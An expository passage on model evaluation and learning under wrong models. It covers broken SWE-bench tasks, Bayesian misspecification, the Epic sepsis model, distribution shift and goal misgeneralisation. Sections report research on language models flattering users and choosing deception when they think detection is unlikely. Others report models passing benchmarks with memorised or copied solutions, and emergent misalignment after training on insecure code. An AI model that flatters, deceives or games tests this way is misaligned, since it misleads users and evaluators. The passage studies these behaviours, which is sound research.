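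Programming tests use hidden automatic checks instead of labels. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from public software projects. For each problem, a model reads a description of a bug and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies the checks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

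| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Checks demand details of the solution that the description doesn't mention | 35.5% |
| Checks cover extra features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one case, the checks import a function called `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the description, so a correct solution fails if it gives the function a different name.

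The 59.4% is a share of the hard problems only, and amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full benchmark of 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room for legitimate improvement.

OpenAI tested three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. The problems had evidently been in the models' training data, another case of leakage. A model that has memorized the original fix can also pass checks that reject other correct solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the checks required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning included roughly which version of the software had introduced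 it.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit of the whole set, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable as written. OpenAI's figures are higher, but they also include tasks whose checks let incomplete solutions pass.

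The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 249 tasks are broken, only 65.9% are sound, so a model that passes 80.3% must have passed at least 105 broken ones. If only 200 are broken, it must still have passed at least 56. Overly lenient checks explain some of these passes, but OpenAI lists them as the main fault in only about 30 tasks (4.1%) by the agents' count and 69 (9.4%) by the engineers'. To pass the other broken tasks, the models must have met requirements that the description left out or got wrong. They may have guessed some of these requirements from the surrounding code. They may also have copied some solutions, since The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that certain models had taken the solution from the project's change history.

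For that reason, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents. The change lifted OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, from 65 points to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8 at 73. A buyer who relied on the index might have chosen a different product after the change, although neither product had improved.

Audits repair this sort of defect, and they are getting cheaper now that AI agents can do much of the checking. But the agents and the engineers agreed on the type of fault in only 74% of cases, so human review still matters. OpenAI also wants experienced developers to write new tasks for testing models, because the existing ones come from changes that programmers had discussed at length and never meant as self-contained problems. A larger benchmark drawn from the same kind of project would measure the pass rate more precisely,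 but it would probably contain about the same share of broken tasks.

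## When the agent's model cannot represent the world

Accurate data can't lead a learner to an explanation it can't consider. A Bayesian agent begins with a set of models and gives each one a weight. After every observation, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability of that observation under the model, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. A model outside the set starts with zero weight and stays there, whatever the data. If the set leaves out the true model, the agent is misspecified and can only choose among wrong models.

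### The least bad model

In 1966, the statistician Robert Berk worked out where such an agent's beliefs end up. They concentrate on the models closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $Q$ be the true distribution of an observation $Y$ and $Q_\theta$ its distribution according to model $\theta$, with $q$ and $q_\theta$ for the probabilities they give to each value. Then

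$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,Q_\theta)=\mathbb{E}_Q\left[\ln\frac{q(Y)}{q_\theta(Y)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero if the model is exactly right and positive otherwise. Swapping the two distributions usually changes its value, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense.

It comes straight out of Bayes' rule. Multiplying probabilities amounts to adding their logarithms, and over many independent observations the average logarithm approaches its expected value. After $n$ observations, the weight of model $\theta$ relative to the best available model $\theta_m$ has therefore shrunk by a factor of roughly

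$$e^{-n\left[\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_\theta)-\mathrm{KL}(Q\|Q_{\theta_m})\right]}$$

*Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a fair coin and an agent that believes the chance of heads must be 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The divergences of these four models from the true distribution are 0.144, 0.087, 0.020 and 0.511, so the agent becomes certain of 0.6, which has the smallest. If the agent starts with equal weight on each model, 100 flips typically bring the odds of 0.6 against 0.3 to about 800 to 1, and further flips tend to make it more confident in 0.6 even though the true chance is 0.5.

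If two models are equally close to the truth, the agent's beliefs never settle. Suppose the agent is watching flips of a fair coin but allows only two probabilities of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so a lead of ten heads turns even odds into 59,049 to 1. After 10,000 flips, there is a more than 90% chance that one side leads by at least ten. The agent is then nearly certain of one wrong model, and if the flips continue, it will at some point be nearly certain of the other.

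KL divergence also does not depend on what the agent wants. Suppose the example shopkeeper, whose actual demand is uniform between 0 and 100, can entertain only two models. Model A puts 10% of days between 0 and 30, 50% between 30 and 60, and 40% above 60. Model B puts 80% of days between 0 and 60 and 20% above 60. Both spread the days evenly within each band. A has a divergence of 0.18 and B of 0.10, so the shopkeeper comes to believe B and orders 45, forgoing 5.6 a day. A describes demand less accurately, but it would have led to the best order, 60.

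### When actions produce the data

The coin behaves the same way whatever the agent thinks of it. A shopkeeper's orders, by contrast, affect what the shopkeeper gets to see. Esponda and Pouzo, in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014), extended Berk's result to agents in this position. The agent's actions produce data, the data favour the least bad model, and that model recommends actions. A Berk-Nash equilibrium is a point where this loop reproduces itself. Formally, it is a pattern of behaviour $\sigma$, giving the probability of each action $a$, for which some belief meets two conditions:

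1. Every action in the pattern is optimal under the belief.
2. The belief gives weight only to models that minimise $\sum_a \sigma(a)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid a)\,\|\,Q_\theta(\cdot\mid a)\big)$, the average divergence over the data that the pattern produces.

Their main theorem is that if behaviour settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium. It doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle.

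Their 2026 review includes the case of an overconfident worker, illustrated here with invented numbers. Average output is the sum of ability and effort, multiplied by a rate of return, and effort $a$ costs $a^2/2$. The best effort therefore equals the rate of return. Ability and the rate of return are both actually 1, but the worker is convinced that ability is 2. At an effort of 1, output averages 2, while the worker's formula gives 3 times the rate of return. The worker concludes that the rate is only 0.67 and cuts effort to match. Output falls, the estimated rate falls to 0.625, and both effort and estimate approach 0.618. At that point the model predicts an average output of 1.618, which is exactly what the worker produces.

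An agent whose model can represent the world can also get stuck on a false belief if it never tries the action that would disprove it. Trying that action solves the problem, but trying different levels of effort doesn't solve the worker's. No single rate of return fits the results at every level of effort, and a worker who never doubts the figure for ability will choose the rate that fits best on average.

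In another of the review's examples, behaviour never settles. A seller can charge 2 and sell 34 units on average, or charge 10 and sell 2. The seller considers only a range of straight-line demand curves that excludes the true one. While the price is 2, the best-fitting line predicts sales of 10 units at a price of 10, so the seller switches. Sales are then poor, and the lines that fit them imply that a price of 2 would earn more, so the seller switches back. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 10 one time in 36. Average revenue is then 66.7, again matching the model's forecast, although charging 2 every time would earn 68.

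### The shop's shrinking orders

Suppose the example shopkeeper writes down sales and takes them for demand. Customers who find the shelf empty leave no trace in the record. (They don't change their habits either, unlike people who respond to a system's predictions.) The shopkeeper assumes that demand is uniform between 0 and some maximum, and estimates the maximum as twice the average of last season's records. The best order is 60% of the maximum, so an order of $q_t$ this season leads to

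$$q_{t+1}=1.2\left(q_t-\frac{q_t^2}{200}\right)$$

next season, if seasons are long enough for chance to average out.

| Season | Order | Average recorded sales | Estimated maximum demand | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 42 | 84 | 90 |
| 2 | 50.4 | 37.7 | 75.4 | 87.7 |
| 3 | 45.2 | 35.0 | 70.0 | 84.6 |
| 4 | 42.0 | 33.2 | 66.4 | 81.9 |
| Limit | 33.3 | 27.8 | 55.6 | 72.2 |

The shopkeeper starts with the best possible order and abandons it. At the limit, the records average 27.8, which is also the average of a uniform distribution between 0 and 55.6, so the estimate stops changing. Profit doesn't alert the shopkeeper to the error either, because the shop makes 72.2 a day when the model forecasts 50, which looks like good luck.

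This resembles Berk-Nash equilibrium but isn't an instance of it, because the shopkeeper matches a mean instead of choosing the most likely model. Choosing the most likely model would be worse. For a uniform distribution starting at 0, the maximum that makes the records most likely is the largest record, which here is the order itself. Orders would then fall by 40% every season, from 60 to 36 to 21.6 and on towards zero.

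Anyone who looked at the individual records would notice the mistake. At an order of 33.3, the shelf empties on two days in three, so two-thirds of the records show the same number. A continuous uniform distribution gives zero probability to any exact number. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* excludes such cases by assuming that at least one model in the set gives some probability to everything that can happen.

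Airlines can make a similar mistake. Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (2006), analyse an airline that uses past high-fare sales to decide how many seats to hold back for passengers paying a high fare. The airline ignores that some of those passengers will buy a cheap ticket if they can get one. In their analysis, high-fare sales fall, so the airline lowers its estimate of high-fare demand and holds back fewer seats. More cheap tickets then go on sale, and high-fare sales fall again. The shop doesn't record the customers who find an empty shelf, and the airline doesn't count passengers who would have paid the high fare but bought a cheap ticket, so both treat the result of their own decision as a fact about demand.

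### Flattery and deception under a wrong model

Chatbots sometimes agree with users who are wrong, a habit researchers call sycophancy. If raters prefer flattery, a system trained on their ratings has simply received the wrong objective. Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, offer an explanation that also covers cases where honesty would earn better ratings. They apply Esponda and Pouzo's theory to an agent that can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Agreeing earns a reward with probability $p_S$ and correcting with probability $p_H$. The agent, however, assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It believes that agreeing pays off with some probability $\theta$ and correcting with probability $1-\theta$. If it agrees in a proportion $\pi$ of cases, its best-fitting estimate is

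$$\theta^*=\pi p_S+(1-\pi)(1-p_H)$$

and it prefers to agree whenever $\theta^*$ is above one half.

Suppose agreeing succeeds 60% of the time and correcting succeeds 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees sees a 60% success rate, concludes that correcting would succeed only 40% of the time, and keeps agreeing.

| Chance of reward | Agent with the wrong model | Agent with the correct model |
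|---|---|---|
| Correcting above ½, agreeing below ½ | Corrects | Corrects |
| Agreeing above ½, correcting below ½ | Agrees | Agrees |
| Both above ½ | Either habit can persist | Does whichever pays more |
| Both below ½ | Switches back and forth | Does whichever pays more |

The theorem is sound, but it depends on the assumption that the two probabilities add up to 1. Xu and colleagues chose this assumption as a simple example of many possible errors, and they don't show that any language model makes it. Their account of hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods, is the same theorem with the actions renamed.

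To test the theory, Xu and colleagues gave six models (two versions of Qwen, and one each of DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano) a series of users with false beliefs, such as that the earth is flat. They told the models to maximise a satisfaction score by agreeing with the users or correcting them. They did not retrain the models, which saw only their last ten choices and scores. They ran 50 rounds for each of 100 combinations of the two reward probabilities, and repeated each run ten times.

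The models' behaviour broadly matched the table. They mostly corrected users when only correcting was well rewarded and mostly agreed when only agreeing was. Results varied widely between runs when both were well rewarded, and switching was most frequent when both were poorly rewarded. Xu and colleagues say these results rule out explanations in which the agent has a correct model of its environment, but a much simpler learner with no theory of what users want would produce a similar pattern. A learner that repeats whatever just earned a reward, and switches after a failure, would also persist when rewards are common and switch when they are rare.

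A different history would distinguish the explanations better. Suppose a model sees 85 cases of agreeing with a user, 60% of them rewarded, and 15 cases of correcting one, about 90% of them rewarded. A learner that estimates the two reward rates separately will correct the next user, while one that assumes the rates add up to 1 will arrive at a $\theta^*$ of 0.525 and agree.

The second theorem concerns deception. Honesty earns a certain payoff $V_H$, while deception earns more, $V_S$, if it succeeds and less, $V_F$, if someone catches it. Deception is worthwhile if the agent thinks the chance of getting caught is below

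$$p_{\text{critical}}=\frac{V_S-V_H}{V_S-V_F}$$

In the experiment, the payoffs were 10, 100 and −100, so the threshold was 0.45. The agent can only believe that the risk of getting caught lies within a fixed range. If the whole range is below the threshold, the agent deceives forever, however often it gets caught. If the whole range is above the threshold, it never deceives. If the range spans the threshold and the true risk is above it, honesty is an equilibrium but fragile, because an honest agent never learns the true risk and could justify deceiving.

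Xu and colleagues used the prompt to give the models these beliefs. They told the "overconfident" agent that the risk was under 10% and that "you rarely update this belief, even after failures". This agent chose the exploit nearly 100% of the time, even as the true risk approached 100%. They told the "pessimistic" agent that the risk was over 90%, and it almost never chose the exploit, even when there was no risk. They told a third agent to estimate the risk from experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%, and it chose the exploit more often than the pessimistic agent and less often than the overconfident one.

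The models followed their prompts. This isn't evidence that models hold such beliefs when nobody dictates them, or that their beliefs resist correction. The pessimistic agent's prompt also made safety the agent's highest priority, which changed its goals as well as its beliefs.

Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that safety depends on an agent's prior beliefs and not on the size of rewards or penalties, but their own theorems don't support this. In the flattery model, the set of possible beliefs stays the same throughout and the rewards determine the outcome. In the deception model, the threshold depends only on payoffs. If an agent can only believe that the risk is between 5% and 10%, raising the reward for honesty from 10 to 95 lowers the threshold to 2.5%, and the agent becomes permanently honest with no change in its beliefs. Raising the penalty from 100 to 2,000 lowers the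 threshold to 4.3% and has the same effect. The theorem shows only that the true risk makes no difference to what the agent ends up doing if its range of beliefs lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

The same arithmetic limits the proposed remedy of building agents that can't estimate the risk as low. At the experiment's payoffs, a minimum risk estimate of 50% would be enough. If the prize for successful deception rose to 1,000, the minimum would need to be 90%, and an agent with the 50% minimum could justify deception again. The agent would also turn down honest gambles whose actual risks were low.

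### Consistent choices from a misread menu

An agent can also be wrong about which options are available. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) studies an AI system that recommends one option from each menu a decision-maker faces. The system applies a preference ranking to its own interpretation of the menu, which may differ from the actual menu. The paper's conditions for consistent choices ensure that any mistakes come from misinterpretation alone. But a system can meet these conditions and still recommend a different option than it would if it read the menu correctly. Ruling that out requires the interpretation to be "grounded", meaning that it matches the actual choice problem.

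Suppose the shopkeeper's purchasing assistant can't read scanned price lists and ignores any supplier that sends one, unless no other supplier is available. Supplier A charges 1.8 per unit and sends a scan. B charges 2 and C charges 2.2, and both send text. The assistant picks B whenever B is available, and C when the choice is between A and C. These choices are consistent with ranking B first, C second and A last, so they would pass any test of coherence. But the assistant overpays on every unit A could have supplied, by 0.2 when it buys from B and 0.4 when it buys from C. Someone who studied its choices might also conclude that it dislikes A.

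### Checking, exploring and widening the model

The easiest remedy is to compare the data with the model's predictions. In the shop, a chart of daily sales would be enough. But a check finds only the kinds of mismatch it looks for, and the overconfident worker's model would pass every check made at the usual level of effort. The agent must also allow for the possibility that its model is wrong, which a standard Bayesian agent never does. *Rational Misspecification* (Eilat and Eliaz, 2024) cites work on learners that regularly test their model against an alternative and switch if the result passes some threshold, but somebody still has to supply the alternative.

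Exploration produces data that the usual behaviour would not. If the shop stocks 100 units for a season, it never runs out and its records show true demand, but it makes 22.2 a day less than the 72.2 it had been making. The shopkeeper then correctly estimates a maximum of 100 and orders 60. If the shopkeeper still treats sales as demand, the next orders fall to 50.4 and 45.2, and the decline begins again. Exploration helps the flattering agent more. At reward rates of 60% and 90%, it permanently escapes flattery if it corrects users more than 20% of the time, even though its model is still wrong.

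A wider set of models can address the error itself by letting the shopkeeper treat an empty shelf as a sign that demand was at least as large as the order. At an order of 33.3, the shelf empties on two days in three, which fits a uniform distribution up to 100, so the shopkeeper goes back to ordering 60 and stays there. This works only if the shopkeeper records when stock runs out and demand really is uniform. A shopkeeper who allowed for any distribution would learn nothing from these records about how far demand exceeds 33.3, and would have to pay for exploration too. Very wide sets have another problem, which Esponda and Pouzo trace to work by Diaconis and Freedman in 1986. With infinitely many parameters, a prior can appear to cover every possibility yet give no weight to models close to the truth in KL divergence, and the agent may then never learn the truth.

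A better model isn't always worth its price, but an agent with a wrong model will struggle to tell when it is. Eilat and Eliaz propose an upper limit on what the agent should pay, which is the most that keeping its current plan could cost it under any model consistent with what it already knows. Suppose the shopkeeper orders 33.3, knows how often stock runs out, and is sure that demand never exceeds 100. In the worst case, demand is 100 on every day that stock runs out, and an order of 100 would earn 88.9 a day more than the current one. The shopkeeper can therefore reasonably refuse a market survey that costs more than 88.9 a day. The limit is much less useful for judging cheaper surveys, since one costing 50 a day would be well below it but would raise profit by only 17.8.

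## When the world changes after training

Suppose a factory near the example shop closes, and daily demand goes from uniform between 0 and 100 units to uniform between 0 and 50. For orders of up to 50 units, expected profit becomes $3q-q^2/20$, which peaks at 45 for an order of 30. The ordering program still buys 60 units, which always covers demand, so the shop takes in 125 a day on average, pays the supplier 120 and earns 5. The objective, the records and the model of demand were all correct when the program learned from them, but the shop now earns 40 a day less than it would by ordering 30 units.

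A person watching the shop would soon suspect a change. Demand used to exceed 50 on half of all days, so the chance of ten days in a row without that happening was about 1 in 1,000. A program that simply adds each new day to its records adjusts much more slowly. With 1,000 old days on file, 100 new ones lower the order only to 56, for a profit of 13, and it takes 1,000 new ones to lower it to 40. Deleting the old days would speed this up, but the program would then have to estimate demand from very few days, and it would lack useful data if the factory reopened.

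### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by splitting the joint distribution of inputs $x$ and outcome $y$ in two ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$, the inputs | $P(y\mid x)$ | A clinic starts seeing older patients, but the risk of illness at each age is as before |
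| Label shift | $P(y)$, the class frequencies | $P(x\mid y)$ | Flu season begins, and more patients have flu, with the usual symptoms |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$, the relation between input and outcome | Possibly $P(x)$ | A new strain of flu rarely causes fever, so fever is a weaker sign of flu |

Each kind of shift needs a different repair. Under covariate shift, a model that is accurate at every age needs no repair. If it is accurate only at common ages, its developers can retrain it with more weight on the old examples that resemble the new patients. This method requires only the new patients' ages, but it fails for any age missing from the old data.

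Label shift changes the right prediction even for an identical patient. Suppose that when 5% of patients have flu, a patient with certain symptoms has a 20% chance of having it. If 20% of patients have flu, the same symptoms mean a 54% chance. Anyone who knows the new frequency can make this correction with Bayes' rule, without retraining the model. Under concept shift, this correction doesn't work, and the developers need new outcomes to learn from.

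### A bound on error in a new domain

Shai Ben-David and colleagues, in *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), bounded how badly a yes-or-no classifier can do after a shift. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of classifier $h$ in the source domain, where it trained, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate in the target domain, where it works. Then for every $h$ in the model class $\mathcal H$,

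$$\varepsilon_T(h)\;\le\;\varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}(S,T)+\lambda$$

The middle term measures how much the inputs differ between the two domains, counting only differences that affect how often classifiers in $\mathcal H$ disagree. Half of $d_{\mathcal H\Delta\mathcal H}$ is the largest gap, over all pairs of classifiers in $\mathcal H$, between a pair's disagreement rates in the two domains. The last term, $\lambda$, is the lowest combined error, $\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T$, of any single classifier in $\mathcal H$. If $\lambda$ is large, no classifier in the class has low error in both domains.

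For the proof, let $h^*$ be the classifier with the lowest combined error. Whenever $h$ errs in the target domain, either $h^*$ errs too or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate in the target domain is at most their rate in the source domain plus the middle term. In the source domain, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong.

Suppose the shop sells out of ice cream on every day above 20 degrees, but its program predicts this only above 22. $\mathcal H$ contains every rule of the form "sells out above $t$ degrees". Temperatures in the training data were uniform between 10 and 30, so the program was wrong on 10% of days. In summer they are uniform between 20 and 30, and it is wrong on 20%. The middle term is 0.5, because half the training days were below 20 degrees and no summer days are. The rule with $t = 20$ is always right, so $\lambda$ is zero. The bound is therefore 10%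 + 50% = 60%, three times the actual error.

Now suppose that a rival's kiosk opens in summer and the shop sells out only above 25 degrees. The program's error rises to 30%. The kiosk doesn't affect the temperatures, so the first two terms stay the same. Only $\lambda$ changes, from 0 to 0.25, and measuring it requires summer sales records. The bound is useful mainly for showing which changes unlabelled data can reveal. Like the Wasserstein bound on the rational risk gap, it contains a distance between domains that more training data can't reduce.

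### The Epic sepsis model

When a deployed model performs poorly, it can be hard to tell how much of the failure comes from a shift in the data. In 2018, Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The model is a penalised logistic regression, and Healthcare Innovation reports that it drew on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

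Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model after hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. At the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis (67%). It raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18% of the total), and only about one in eight of those stays involved sepsis. Just 183 patients with sepsis had an alert and had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the patients for whom an alert could have made the most difference.

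According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses because it produces fewer false alarms. A higher threshold would also miss more cases, and changing the threshold does not change the AUC.

The researchers themselves attributed the result mostly to labels. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had therefore trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official ones and removed scores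 that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two sides defined sepsis differently.

The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotics, which doctors give when they already suspect an infection. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary, cites figures showing that the model's success at picking out high-risk patients falls from 87% to 63% for predictions made before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone ordered a blood culture. Much of the gap between Epic's result and Michigan's may therefore come from a proxy label and leakage, which would have been faults even without any shift.

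Comparisons between hospitals are better evidence of a shift, because they keep the model and testing method the same. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites were hospitals in a single study, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

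The AUC doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, so a pure label shift would have left it unchanged. The patients themselves, or how staff treated and recorded them, must have differed too. Patel and colleagues also mention overfitting and changes over time as possible reasons Epic's models did worse than advertised.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own patients' data. By August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

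In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each adapted the model to their own records. For each site, they chose the threshold that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
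|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The original model ran in the background on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model scored higher at every site. A hospital that copies its threshold from another site can miss cases. Michigan had to lower its threshold to 14 to catch 60% of cases, and would have caught fewer with MetroHealth's threshold of 35. Alerts remained a burden at all four sites, which had 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis in the following 12 hours.

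The results exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The study also didn't test whether the alerts saved lives.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy silently on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham. With the same scores for the same patients, the AUC was 0.94, 0.89 or 0.85 depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they applied. The AUC also depended on which patients were included. Under the definition used in training, it was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and these patients are easy to rank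 below those with sepsis. A hospital that compared the AUC for its own admitted patients with the overall figure would see what looks like a large failure, even though neither the model nor the illness had changed.

Measured performance also depends on whether a model is judged once per hospital stay or on each prediction. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, tested the version without local training on 31,951 stays at Tufts Medicine. The model had an AUC of 0.86 when judged once per stay. When judged on each prediction, it had an AUC of 0.62 and gave about 24 false alerts for every true one. The lack of local training may not explain why 0.62 is lower than the 0.84 that Dutta and colleagues found for individual predictions, because the two figures were calculated differently. Tuttle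 and colleagues calculated the AUC separately for each hour of a stay and then averaged the results, which leaves out the model's ability to tell a new arrival from a patient on day three.

Patel and colleagues recommend that hospitals first run sepsis models on their own patients without showing doctors the alerts. This would reveal a bad alert threshold or a patient population the model doesn't suit, though the results would depend on the definition of sepsis the hospital chose.

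### Equal in testing, different in use

Retraining doesn't determine which of many possible models a developer gets. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain but behave differently elsewhere.

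They introduce the idea with a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person passes on the disease at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, the number infected grows as

$$I(t)\approx I_0\,e^{(\beta-1/D)t}$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta-1/D$. Suppose they show growth of 10% a day. A model with $\beta=0.3$ and $D=5$ fits them exactly as well as one with $\beta=0.15$ and $D=20$, and more early data wouldn't separate the two. A health service that chose between them by their fit so far would be choosing at random, even though infections peak at 6% of the population in the first model and 30% in the second.

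D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern in neural networks. They trained image classifiers that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights and other chance elements of training. The classifiers had almost identical accuracy on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied far more on distorted images, such as pixelated ones. The accuracy of networks that detect eye disease also varied more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data.

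Several models can fit the training data equally well but make different predictions once the world changes. This differs from misspecification, where no available model is right, because one of these models may be right. Empirical risk minimisation gives no reason to choose it over the others. Testing the models on data that imitate the change, such as pictures from a new camera, can distinguish them, but only if someone anticipates the change.

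### The right skill and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, two different goals can fit the training equally well. CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right end, then tested them on levels with the coin in random places. The agents still dodged obstacles skilfully, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

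Unlike the proxies discussed earlier, the reward was correct throughout, because the agent earned it only by getting the coin. In the training levels, however, "get the coin" and "go to the right" earned exactly the same reward, so an agent with either goal had no regret. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new setting, such as getting past obstacles here, but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the failure became much less common.

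Saying that the agent "wants" to go right is partly a choice of description, since its behaviour would also fit other goals, such as reaching the final wall. Whichever description is used, nobody could have told from the training scores where the agent would go when the coin moved.

Jan Betley and colleagues found a related effect in language models in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On selected questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was equally insecure in both cases, but only the first case fit an assistant that means harm. Unlike the CoinRun agents, this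 model was trained on bad behaviour, so the surprising result is how far that behaviour spread.

### What an agent must learn to survive every shift

The CoinRun agents would have coped with a moved coin if they had learned that the coin, and not the end of the level, produces the reward. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, prove a general version of this. They represent the environment as a causal model, which consists of a graph showing which variables directly affect which others, and the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes. A shift is an intervention, an outside change to one or more variables. Suppose an intervention forces the variables $X$ to the values $x$. The causal model gives the probability of everything else by dropping the factors for $X$ and keeping the rest:

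$$P(v\mid do(x))=\prod_{i:\,V_i\notin X}P(v_i\mid pa_i)$$

where $pa_i$ stands for the values of $V_i$'s direct causes.

Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses optimally after every shift in a large set. For almost all decision problems, the agent's choices alone are enough to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility. The second relaxes optimality. If the agent's regret is never more than $\delta$, its choices determine an approximate model $P'$ with

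$$|P'(v_i\mid pa_i)-P(v_i\mid pa_i)|\le\gamma(\delta)$$

where $\gamma(0)=0$ and $\gamma$ grows in proportion to $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Weak causal links may be missing from this approximate model. The third theorem is the converse. An approximately correct causal model is enough to work out a low-regret policy after any such shift, and for any objective that depends on the same variables.

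Choices can reveal probabilities. Suppose a shopkeeper can buy one extra unit for 2, which sells for 5 on a busy day and is wasted on a quiet one. Buying is right if the chance of a busy day is above 0.4. Now suppose we impose dry weather, but with probability $1-r$ a bus strike will make the day quiet regardless. An optimal shopkeeper stops buying when $r$ falls to some critical value. If that value is 0.5, the chance of a busy day in dry weather without a strike must be 0.8, because 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If we impose rain instead and the critical value is 0.8, the chance is 0.5. Because we imposed the weather in both cases, the difference shows that weather affects trade and isn't merely correlated with it.

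If the shopkeeper's regret can be as high as 0.1, the dry-weather switch can come anywhere between 0.475 and 0.525, so the inferred probability lies between 0.76 and 0.84. In simulations of 1,000 random environments with two hidden variables, Richens and Everitt likewise recovered the causal model less accurately as they allowed the agent more regret.

This goes further than Savage's theorem, which infers an agent's beliefs from consistent choices whether or not those beliefs are true. The shopkeeper's choices reveal the real probabilities because the shopkeeper chooses well under every shift.

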